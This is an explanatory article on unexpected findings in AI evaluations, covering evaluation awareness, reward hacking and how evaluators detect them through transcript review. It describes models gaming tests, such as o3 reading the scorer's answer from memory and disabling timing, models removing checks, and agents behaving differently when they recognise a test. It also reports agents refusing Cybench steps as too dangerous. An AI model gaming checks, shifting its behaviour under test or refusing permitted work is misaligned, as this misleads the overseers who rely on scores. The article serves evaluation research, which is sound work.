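# Unexpected findings in AI evaluations: how to record, rank, follow up and report results the test was not looking for

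## What a side finding is and how an evaluation produces one

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which researchers give the system a set of tasks, score its output by a fixed rule, and report a number. Developers use these numbers to decide whether a model is ready for release, and governments use them to judge whether it is dangerous. The property an evaluation is designed to measure is called the target property. A side finding is a result that turns up during the evaluation and concerns a property the designers did not set out to measure. For example, a model may rewrite the checks on its work instead of doing the work during a test of programming skill, or comment on the test itself during a test of memory.

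Most side findings turn out not to matter. A few have changed what researchers study, and some have been the first sign of harm in progress. Telling them apart is hard because a side finding at first lacks the repeated measurements, comparison group and agreed way of counting that an evaluation provides for its target property.

### From a task to a score

The systems in question are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. In the simplest evaluation the model answers a question and the evaluator compares the answer with the right one. Newer evaluations test agents, models that work through a job in many steps with the help of software tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the parts of such a test. (Its authors write "trial" for what others call a run, and "grader"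 for what others call a scorer.)

A task is a single test with defined inputs, such as a faulty program and an instruction to repair it, and a criterion for success. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and passes results back to it. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of time. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators make several attempts at each task. By the guide's calculation, a model that succeeds in 75% of its runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. An odd behaviour can likewise appear in some runs and not in others.

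The transcript is the full record of a run: the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The scorer, which may be code, a person or another model, gives the run a score. Often it checks only the state at the end of the run. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, while the scorer checks whether the database contains a reservation. The evaluator then averages the scores over runs and tasks and reports the average.

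Scoring discards nearly all the information in a run. A coding run can include hundreds of commands, but a pass-or-fail scorer records only whether it passed, and the average does not show which runs passed. This is deliberate, since nobody can compare two models by keeping thousands of transcripts in mind. Anthropic's engineers also advise evaluators to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. That is sound advice for measuring the target property, but it means that whatever the model did along the way, good or bad, appears only in the transcript.

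A side finding can barely change a test's score, as a correction to the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model.) The correction concerned BrowseComp, a test that asks agents to find obscure facts on the open web. Anthropic improved its method for detecting answers that the model had reached by unintended means, found three more, and marked them wrong. The score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Someone who saw only the score could not have told this change from noise, even though three transcripts showed the model getting round the test.

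### Surprising scores, bugs and the cases in between

An unexpected score on the target property is not in itself a side finding. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and so had no exactly reproducible answer. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Much of the original shortfall was an artefact, an apparent finding that comes from the test setup and not from the thing tested. The remedy for a bug like this is to fix the test and run it again. Side findings can also be artefacts, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

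Some results fit more than one category. The same guide describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the designers had foreseen. The scorer marked it a failure. This was a bug because the task was flawed, and it affected the target property because the flaw lowered the score. But the run also showed a model searching a policy for gaps, which matters to anyone planning to put such a model in charge of a policy.

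In some of Anthropic's internal tests, files left over from earlier runs were also both a flaw in the test and a source of evidence about the model. Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past code changes) that those runs had left behind. An engineer would call this a failure to isolate the runs, clean the environment and close the ticket. The model would still have the habit of looking through whatever it can reach, but there would be no record of it. A bug can also make a test measure something unintended. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found tasks in its own collection that told the model to reach a stated threshold while the scorer required it to exceed the threshold. Models that followed the instruction lost points to models that ignored it, so part of the difference in scores came from how closely the models followed instructions.

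How to treat a model's intentions in such cases is a separate problem, which NIST, the US standards institute, sets aside when judging whether a measurement is valid. It considers whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Its examples include METR's discovery of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup) during tests of software skill, and work at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which researchers built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Cheating was a side finding for METR, but the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers set out to measure it. Whether a result is a side finding therefore depends on what the test was looking for, not on how important the result is.

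### The planted sentence about pizza

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its strongest model. The *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a test of recall over long documents. The testers inserted a target sentence, the "needle", into a large body of unrelated text, the "haystack", and asked a question that only the needle answered. They chose the needle and its question at random from 30 pairs for each prompt. The haystack came from either a collection of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham or a collection of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. The testers varied the needle's position and the length of the text, up to 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and made 20 variations of each combination. They ended the prompt with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence in the documents, which reduced refusals.

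Opus clearly outperformed the older Claude 2.1 on the target property. It recalled the needle 99.4% of the time on average and 98.3% of the time at the full length, compared with 94.5% and 92.7% for Claude 2.1.

One needle stated that the most delicious pizza topping combination is figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, and attributed this to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus answered the question by returning that sentence. It added that the sentence seemed out of place among documents on programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and that someone might have put it there as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". A scorer that looks for the planted fact would mark the reply correct with or without this remark. Somebody noticed the remark because they were reading samples.

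In the model card, Anthropic claims only that "in certain instances" the model recognised that the task was synthetic, and that the contrived nature of such tests could become a limitation as models improve. Anthropic printed one full reply and gave no count, so the base rate, the share of all runs in which the behaviour occurs, is unknown. The public reaction was stronger. Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at the company, described the episode on social media, and VentureBeat reported the researchers' surprise that the model seemed to detect the test. Jim Fan of Nvidia, quoted by Showmetech (2024), thought people were reading too much into it. He attributed the apparent self-awareness to pattern-matching on training data that humans had written or rated, and thought a human annotator might well have written or preferred a similar answer.

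Fan's explanation is plausible, and a single reply cannot rule it out. The setup also made the remark more likely, because a random sentence about pizza in the middle of essays on startups does look planted. But his objection is about whether the model has something like self-awareness, and the practical worry does not depend on that. If a model's output differs when the input looks like a test, whatever the reason, results from tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The remark did not harm the measurement here, because Opus still answered the question.

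### From a remark to a measured quantity

Evaluators have since named the behaviour and begun to measure it, so a side finding has become a target property. In 2025 Apollo Research was testing models for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend) when it noticed that some models, especially versions of Claude, sometimes recognised that they were in an alignment evaluation. Apollo called this "evaluation awareness". It then showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a real test transcript and asked it to guess the test's purpose. The model almost always identified a test of alignment.

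Measurements soon showed that a model's spontaneous remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that counted only remarks like the one about pizza would have concluded that awareness was declining.

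The rate also depends heavily on the model and the test. On prompts from MASK, an honesty test, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of outputs from each of six models. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal states to study Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these numbers and objects that the system card offers little estimate of how, or how much, the behaviour changed.

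Some evidence from OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, suggests that models can behave worse when they recognise a test, contrary to the usual fear that they behave better. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. What the models thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than recognising it as a test. Runs in which the model guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it supposed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases were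 only approximately matched to real ones, and six models are few, so the size of the gap is uncertain. More generally, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. A model's remark that it suspects a test therefore doesn't show the direction of the error.

### Two ways to go wrong

The 2024 remark was one oddity among many at the time, and it looks like an obvious lead only in hindsight. No team has time to pursue every oddity. Triage means deciding which findings to act on now, which to study later and which to set aside. It can fail by dropping a finding that matters or by spending time on noise.

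Reducing one error usually increases the other. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the same trade-off for models that search conversations for misbehaviour. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall (in a different sense from the memory test's) is the share of real cases that the search flags. In an invented example, a behaviour occurs in 10 of 10,000 runs, and a filter catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the rest. The team then has about 109 transcripts to read, of which 9 are real cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 18 hours. A stricter filter would save most of that time but might miss most of those 9 cases.

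The costs are unequal in a way that distorts judgement. Wasted hours are visible to everyone on the team, while a dropped finding leaves no trace unless someone else meets it later. Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour in a model fine-tuned only on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, began as a side finding that a busier team might have let go. On the other hand, a team that chases every oddity will not finish its evaluation, and reading transcripts is slow, tiring work. The sensible response is to spend a little on many findings and a lot on very few, which requires an order of work:

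1. Notice. Somebody, or some reviewer model, has to look at more than the score.
2. Record. The team saves the transcript and the exact setup before anyone changes either.
3. Act if urgent. If a run may be harming someone outside the test, the team stops it first and investigates afterwards.
4. Check. The team finds out whether the behaviour recurs, and whether the model or the setup produced it.
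5. Rank. Findings that survive the check compete for the time available.
6. Correct the score. A behaviour that nobody has time to study may still have inflated or lowered the number that the evaluation was meant to produce.
7. Follow up. For the few findings that deserve it, the team designs a new test with the behaviour as its target property.
8. Report. Readers learn what turned up, how often, how hard the team looked, and what it left unexamined.

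## How scientists have caught and missed surprising results

Scientists have long had to decide which odd results deserve attention. Historians and sociologists have studied this problem by collecting stories of accidental discovery, in which someone notices something strange, follows it up and is rewarded. Psychologists sat in on laboratory meetings and counted how often results surprised the people who had produced them. They found that surprises were so common that nobody could follow up all of them.

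### Merton's definition and Yaqub's four types

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described a pattern in which an "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" leads a researcher to a new theory. A datum is unanticipated when it is a by-product of work on another question, anomalous when it conflicts with accepted theory or established facts, and strategic when it bears on a more general theory. Whether it is strategic depends on the observer as much as on the datum, because the observer has to know enough to see the connection. Claude 3 Opus's remark about the planted pizza sentence was unanticipated by this standard, and arguably anomalous. It was strategic only for readers who already wondered whether models behave differently when tested, and other readers could reasonably take it for a joke.

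Such discoveries are usually called serendipity. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, drew on six months in Merton's archive to compile 118 discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous. He sorts them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what kind of problem the discovery solved.

In the Walpolian type of serendipity (after Horace Walpole, who first used the word in 1754), researchers try to solve one problem and solve another. In 1897 Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation. He found that yeast extract with no whole cells could still turn sugar into alcohol, which founded the study of enzymes. In the Mertonian type, researchers solve the problem they set out to solve, but by an unexpected route. Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

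The other two types begin with research that isn't aimed at a particular problem. Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugars in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, and so discovered saccharin. Yaqub calls this type Bushian, after the science administrator Vannevar Bush, because people already wanted a sweetener. In the Stephanian type, named for the economist Paula Stephan, the problem comes later. In 1903 Benedictus dropped a glass flask and saw that the broken pieces held together because a dried chemical had left a film inside. He later learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents, and his discovery led to safety glass.

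Most side findings in AI evaluations are Walpolian, since the evaluator has a target property and finds something about a different one.

Yaqub also asks how the discoveries came about. In one of his cases, a routine laboratory rule delayed the discovery. Warren, a pathologist, kept seeing bacteria in stomach biopsies when specialists believed that none lived there. His colleague Marshall tried for months to grow them, but the laboratory assumed they were a type that grows in two days and threw out any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours. The bacteria finally grew when plates were left in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend. The 48-hour rule was sensible for the type the laboratory expected, but it meant that earlier plates were thrown out before these slower bacteria could appear.

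The second case concerns how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light. Many researchers had measured this carefully, always under the same lighting. Kelner and Dulbecco were sloppier. They sometimes left their plates near a window and discovered that survival depends on daylight. The biologist Salvador Luria thought a little untidiness often helps, provided the experimenter knows which parts of the experiment are untidy. Otherwise nobody can trace an odd result to its cause.

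### The rabbits with collapsed ears

For *The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits* (1958), the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox interviewed two medical researchers, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner. Working separately in New York, both had injected rabbits with papain, a protein-digesting enzyme from the papaya plant. Both saw the rabbits' ears droop, but only Thomas turned the observation into a discovery.

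Thomas was testing the idea that enzymes of this kind cause the damage to the heart and blood vessels seen in some diseases. He tried three that were easy to get, trypsin, ficin and papain, and none produced that damage. But the rabbits' ears collapsed within hours of every papain injection. He immediately had thin sections of the ears cut and stained by the standard methods, and saw nothing wrong with them. He did not suspect the cartilage because, like most of his colleagues, he thought of it as a dull, inactive tissue. His other research was going well and he was short of rabbits, so he let the matter drop.

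Thomas came back to the drooping ears several years later, when his main work had stalled and he was teaching medical students. This time he cut sections from treated and untreated ears and compared them. The treated ears had lost much of their cartilage matrix, the material between the cells that keeps an ear stiff. The loss left no wound or scar, so it was very hard to see without a normal ear for comparison. The matrix returned in three or four days and the ears stood up again, until another injection made them droop. Thomas published the finding in 1956. *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears* credits the experiment with leading to the identification of the body's own enzymes that destroy tissue in diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

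Kellner also had the ears sectioned, but he was interested in heart muscle and never considered cartilage. His laboratory routinely used the ears to check whether a batch of papain was potent. The technicians all knew about the effect, but nobody saw a need to explain why it happened. Meanwhile, his group followed up another unexpected effect of papain, on blood clotting, which was closer to what they already knew.

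According to the interviews, both Thomas and Kellner noticed the ears and examined them, and the same belief about cartilage misled both. The interviews therefore do not support the conclusion that Thomas was curious and Kellner was not. Thomas also dropped the finding, but later, during a slack period, he thought of comparing the ears with normal ones. Nobody can say which difference between the two scientists mattered most, because there were only two of them and they told their stories after the outcome was known. The case has nevertheless become a standard one, and *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance* (Nguyen and Khuc, 2022) still uses it to try out a theory of serendipity.

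### What people do with data that does not fit

*How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) reviews early psychological experiments suggesting that people are bad at using evidence against their own ideas. In Peter Wason's 1960 task, the experimenter thinks of a rule for sequences of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants propose other sequences and learn whether each one fits. They typically guess "numbers going up by two", try several such sequences, hear that they fit and stop, without discovering that the actual rule is any ascending sequence.

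Klayman and Ha objected in 1987 that testing examples you expect to fit the rule is often an efficient strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guess, so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, the strategy soon produces a counterexample.

Two later experiments are closer to laboratory conditions. Gorman told some participants in a rule-finding task that the feedback might contain errors, although none of it did. Participants he had told to look for disconfirming evidence then found the rule less often, partly because they blamed unwelcome results on error and partly because they spent their time double-checking. Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist at McGill University, gave participants a simulated molecular biology laboratory. Most ignored inconsistent data while they were struggling to reach their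 first goal. When he changed the task so that participants could reach this goal before they met the inconsistent data, most used it. A team trying to get a score out before a model's release is in much the same position as Dunbar's first group.

"Ignoring" a surprising result can mean several different things. In the early 1990s, Chinn and Brewer surveyed psychological experiments and the history of science and listed seven responses to anomalous data. The table applies their list to the pizza remark as an illustration, and does not imply that anyone at Anthropic reasoned in these ways.

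| Response | How it might look for the pizza remark |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Mark the answer correct and move on |
| Reject it, with a reason | Say that a bug must have mixed up two transcripts |
| Exclude it as irrelevant | Say that comments on the test are no concern of a recall test |
| Hold it in abeyance | Note it down and expect that existing theory will explain it later |
| Reinterpret it to fit the theory | Say that the model is imitating remarks in its training data |
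| Change a minor part of the theory | Accept that models detect crude plants, and write subtler ones |
| Change the theory | Give up the assumption that models treat tests like ordinary use |

A response early in the list is not necessarily bad science. Rejection is right when the scoring code is broken, as it was in the CORE-Bench case, and a reinterpretation may be true. But the first five responses all leave the theory unchanged, so a person who believes it strongly will find one of them attractive. Chinn and Brewer gave some participants a large amount of evidence that a meteor impact killed the dinosaurs. After reading evidence against the theory, these participants were less willing to abandon it than people who had started with less supporting evidence.

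### Counting surprises in the laboratory

Students doing puzzles for an hour may not behave like scientists working on their own problems. So in 1991 and 1992 Dunbar recorded meetings in leading biology laboratories, interviewed the researchers and read their grant proposals and draft papers. Baker analysed four of the meetings, all from one immunology laboratory. Two postdoctoral researchers each presented their work at two of them. She used interviews and the researchers' own statements to establish what they had predicted, then compared the predictions with their results.

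The four meetings covered 16 experiments with 70 conditions in total (a condition is one version of an experiment, such as cells treated with a particular antibody). The result matched the prediction in 22 conditions and differed from it in 27. In the other 21, either the presenter had made no prediction or Baker could not determine it. The result was therefore unexpected in 39% of all conditions, and in 55% of those with a known prediction.

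The second figure is close to the one Dunbar's work is famous for. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes a *Wired* article saying that more than 50% of the data in the laboratories he studied was unexpected, and more than 75% in some. The share will be lower if the total includes exploratory work, which cannot produce surprises in Baker's sense because nobody has predicted anything.

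The immunologists discussed their unexpected results more than their expected ones. The presenters produced 164 passages of reasoning about unexpected results and 43 about expected ones, and their colleagues made 176 comments on the unexpected results and 23 on the expected ones. (Baker counted a comment more than once if it bore on several conditions.) Of the passages on unexpected results, 161 tried to build theory from them and only 18 tried to explain them away. The scientists offered new hypotheses about 14 of the 27 unexpected results and none of the expected ones.

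Dunbar's own description in Wired is bleaker. He said the scientists were trying to explain away what they did not understand, and that even when an oddity persisted after they carefully repeated the experiment, they might fail to pursue it. These accounts may describe different stages of the work, since a researcher has probably thrown out or repeated the most suspicious results before presenting the rest. Baker studied a single laboratory, and she picked one of the two presenters because an important discovery had happened at one of his meetings. Her numbers are good evidence that surprises are common, but weaker evidence of how well scientists usually treat them.

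Astronomers and physicists looking at their own data show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers studying images of a ring galaxy for 53 minutes and a physicist checking a computer model of a laser striking a pellet for 15 minutes. They coded each feature the scientists mentioned as anomalous or expected, counting only the first mention. Nine of the astronomers' 27 features were anomalous (33%), as were four of the physicist's nine (44%). The astronomers therefore remarked on a new anomaly about every six minutes, and the physicist about every four.

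In both sessions, the scientists returned to anomalies more often than to expected features. Trickett, Trafton and colleagues had analysed the same recordings earlier, in *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*. In the astronomy session, they counted an average of 7.6 later references to each anomaly and 1.5 to each expected feature. The physicist's averages were 3.0 and 1.25. The later chapter divided the sessions differently and got different ratios, but anomalies still received more references than expected features.

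After noticing an anomaly, the scientists usually proposed an explanation and then looked for evidence in the images in front of them, comparing the odd feature with its surroundings. In the astronomy session, four of the five explanations they developed for anomalies drew on the display rather than on theory. Thomas did roughly the same on his second attempt, when he put a normal ear beside the collapsed one. But the habit is not universal, since botanists in a study by Alberdi and colleagues searched their theoretical knowledge for a category that would fit the odd plant. And 13 anomalies from three people are too few to show how scientists in general behave.

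### Surprise as a filter

The common advice to pursue surprises has some support. Kulkarni and Simon studied how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the urea cycle and concluded that his attention to surprising results was crucial. They built a computer model of his reasoning in which following up a surprise takes priority over every other goal. Baker points out that such a rule seems to assume that surprises are rare. Her two presenters brought 27 surprises to four meetings, and following up each one would have led to more experiments and more surprises.

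The advice to pursue surprising results helps little when surprises are common. Suppose that every discovery begins with a surprising result, which is the most favorable assumption for the advice. If 55% of results are surprising, then a surprising result is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as likely to lead to a discovery as a result picked at random. If one result in 1,000 leads to a discovery, then slightly fewer than two surprising results in 1,000 do. A researcher who follows the advice would miss no discoveries but would still have to pursue more than half of all results, and nearly all of those would lead to no discovery.

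The same calculation is more encouraging when surprises are rare. If a reader finds only 1% of an evaluation's runs odd, those runs could be up to 100 times as likely to matter as the average run. So the weight an evaluator should give a surprise depends on how often they are surprised, which few people track.

Many surprises also come from faulty method. Foresight Institute gives the example of filter paper whose bleaching leaves the fibres' surface irregular in a way that affects one particular protein. The effect is real and new, but almost nobody will ever need to know about it. None of the studies above measured what share of surprises has such a cause. According to the Wired account, the oddity usually recurred when scientists repeated the experiment, which suggests that simple mistakes cause only a minority of surprises, although an effect caused by the filter paper would also recur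 if they used the same paper again.

Scientists therefore need further criteria, and Baker inferred several from what the immunologists chose to pursue. The clearest was whether a result both contradicted the researcher's hypothesis and came from the main arm of the experiment rather than a control. All six unexpected results that met both conditions led to new hypotheses, as did six of the 14 that met one and two of the seven that met neither. A result can be unexpected without contradicting the hypothesis. One researcher correctly predicted that a molecule would protect against radiation, but the effect was far stronger than he had expected. He could carry on as planned, so following up the surprise was optional.

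The researchers also favoured results that differed in kind from their usual surprises, that existing knowledge could explain, that fitted their goals, or that promised a large reward for a manageable amount of work. These preferences save time, but some of them led Kellner to miss the rabbit-ear finding. The ears did not fit his interest in muscle, and beliefs about cartilage at the time gave him no way to explain them. One of Baker's immunologists chose not to pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications because he wanted to cure a disease. He may have been right. A team that selects results by how well they fit its goals should expect to miss findings like these.

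Ignoring a surprising result in a control is riskier, because the surprise affects how far anyone can trust the main result. *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery* (Baker and Dunbar, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of control. A baseline control leaves out the key ingredient, and a surprise there can mean that the hypothesis is wrong. A known-standard control applies the procedure to material with a known result, and a surprise there means the procedure may not be working.

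Some recent statistical evidence supports valuing surprise. Evans, Petroff and King (2026) report in *Advancing science by designing for surprise* that the papers with the most surprising combinations of topics and fields are roughly five times as likely to become massive hits. But this measures citations, not truth, and an unusual combination of fields is different from an unexpected experimental result. Evans and colleagues call a surprising finding that rests on one underpowered study "hype", and they want independent methods and varied data behind it before anyone presents it as a large surprise.

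### The discoveries nobody tells stories about

Most of the remaining case for pursuing surprises rests on famous successes such as penicillin. Collections of discoveries leave out the researcher who spent two years on a contaminated dish and learned only that it was contaminated. They therefore can't show how often pursuing a surprise leads to a discovery, because that would require counting the failures too.

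The stories are not always accurate either. Friends sent Merton examples for decades, one of them clipped from an airline magazine. Yaqub reports that Merton wrote reminders in the margins to check whether the stories were authentic, but could not satisfy himself that most of them were. Yaqub required only that an example be plausible, which is enough to classify types but not to estimate how often they occur. Retelling also makes stories more dramatic. In the popular version of the penicillin story, Fleming sees the mould, grasps its potential at once and fights for years to have it accepted. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* describes this version as a myth in the form of a quest.

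Missed discoveries enter the record mainly when someone else makes them later. According to *Successful errors and other odd ways to new discoveries*, Zülzer had probably found the right way to extract insulin before Banting and Best did. He injected his rabbits with too much of the extract, and they died in convulsions. An insulin overdose causes convulsions, so the deaths were a sign that the extract worked, but they made it look poisonous. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, discuss discoveries that scientists neglected at first and others that seem to have come later than they could have, such as the discovery of sex in bacteria. These judgements were all made in hindsight, so a surprise that one laboratory dropped and no other laboratory met again would not appear in such a history.

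A study would settle the matter if it listed surprises as they occurred and then followed all of them for years, including the ones researchers set aside. Baker's analysis comes closest to doing the first part. It covers 27 surprises that were written down before anyone knew which would matter. But she followed them only as far as new hypotheses, which may be wrong.

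## Setting up an evaluation so that surprises are seen

Dunbar's immunologists looked at every result and had predicted most of them, so they could hardly miss a surprise. An evaluation team may produce thousands of runs overnight, look only at the average score, and have no prediction about what the model will do along the way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail scorer gives a coding agent the same zero whether it fails because of a minor syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of a project's code. There are several ways to notice the difference, but each misses something.

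### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to pick runs at random and read their transcripts. The team doesn't have to guess where the oddities are, and the sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often they occur. A reader can also notice things nobody thought to look for, such as the remark about the pizza sentence.

The method works badly for rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 0.7% of runs, a random sample of 100 has about an even chance of containing no example at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the team would need to read about 430 transcripts, which takes roughly 72 hours at ten minutes each. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) gives the same warning about spot checks. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models.)

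Ten minutes may not be enough, since many transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) fill the equivalent of dozens of pages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others to save time. It also recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths and oversampling rare but important cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. A team that oversamples these cases has to weight its counts afterwards, or it will overestimate how common they are.

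### Looking at scores that stand out

Choosing runs by their scores takes less reading. The guide suggests looking at very high and very low scores, runs that barely passed or failed, and tasks where the same model's results vary widely. A model may have found a shortcut if it succeeds in suspiciously few steps, or if it passes hard tasks but fails easy ones.

Low scores can be as informative as high ones. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly poor results when they tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, so a score meant to measure skill was partly measuring willingness.

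Kirgis and colleagues looked for odd scores on individual tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They picked out tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They gave a reviewer model (a language model that reads transcripts) the full run and the reference answer, but not the score, and asked it whether the agent deserved to pass. Then they checked each task by hand.

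They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Dropping any set of tasks that agents usually fail would produce some of that rise. Still, another team had independently found many of the same faults.

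This method misses anything that leaves the score looking normal. An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same low score as one that tries honestly and fails. And if the highest possible score is an ordinary pass, successful cheating doesn't stand out either.

### METR's search for cheating by o3

METR faced both problems when it tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that June, describes two task suites that needed different searches.

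On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, an impossibly good score could reveal cheating. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a step the scoring system needed to measure time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR inspected runs with unusually high scores by hand, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where this revealed reward hacking. Reading every run uncovered far more cases, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so had not produced a high score.

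HCAST, a suite of software tasks, caps all scores at 1 and marks many tasks pass or fail. For these tasks, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs, report suspected cheating and estimate how likely the cheating was to be intentional. Both searches had a "very high false-positive rate", so METR used them only to select runs for people to review.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and said it might have missed some. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or about 30% of runs or more, and on one task it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring code. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and some used a different scaffold.

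The counts also depend on what qualifies as cheating. In one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, but said it was unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is really cheating.

These figures are from 2025 and describe an early version of o3. Newer models have had much higher rates on some tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode suite. It also cites a June 2026 review by Cursor, a maker of programming tools. In that review, a model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution.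 The tests differ, so these numbers do not measure a trend, but a team can't assume cheating will be as rare as it was on HCAST.

### How many flags are real

As with the invented filter described earlier, most flags will be false when the behaviour is rare. If the base rate is METR's 0.7%, 10,000 runs contain 70 cases of cheating. A reviewer model that flags 80% of the cheating runs (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 56 real cases and about 497 honest runs, so about one flag in ten would be real. The reviewer's two rates are assumptions for this example, as METR published neither.

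A more sensitive reviewer would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even if it caught all 70 cases, only one flag in eight would be real. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, raising that share to more than one in three.

CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the runs a reviewer passed over. Its reviewers at first flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, but they became significantly more reliable when CAISI told them how the designers had intended each task to be solved. They performed best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Clearer rules in the task instructions also helped.

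CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models independently read each transcript, along with the task's score, its intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to count and what to leave out. For each suspected case, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages so a person can go straight to them. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. While developing the system, it used disagreements between the models to find unclear rules.

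CAISI applied the system to old transcripts collected for other purposes. On Cybench, GPT-5 had solved three challenges and o3 one by finding the solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair, o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks by means such as removing checks or writing code to suit the tests. People confirmed every successful case. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI shows results for 14 models on guessing the secret answer to a Cybench challenge, and all 14 tried it at least once. None of the guesses succeeded, so no score could have revealed the guessing. A team that keeps its transcripts can later check them for behaviour it wasn't originally looking for, as Anthropic did when it scanned past runs for contact with real systems.

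### Tools for reading transcripts, and their accuracy

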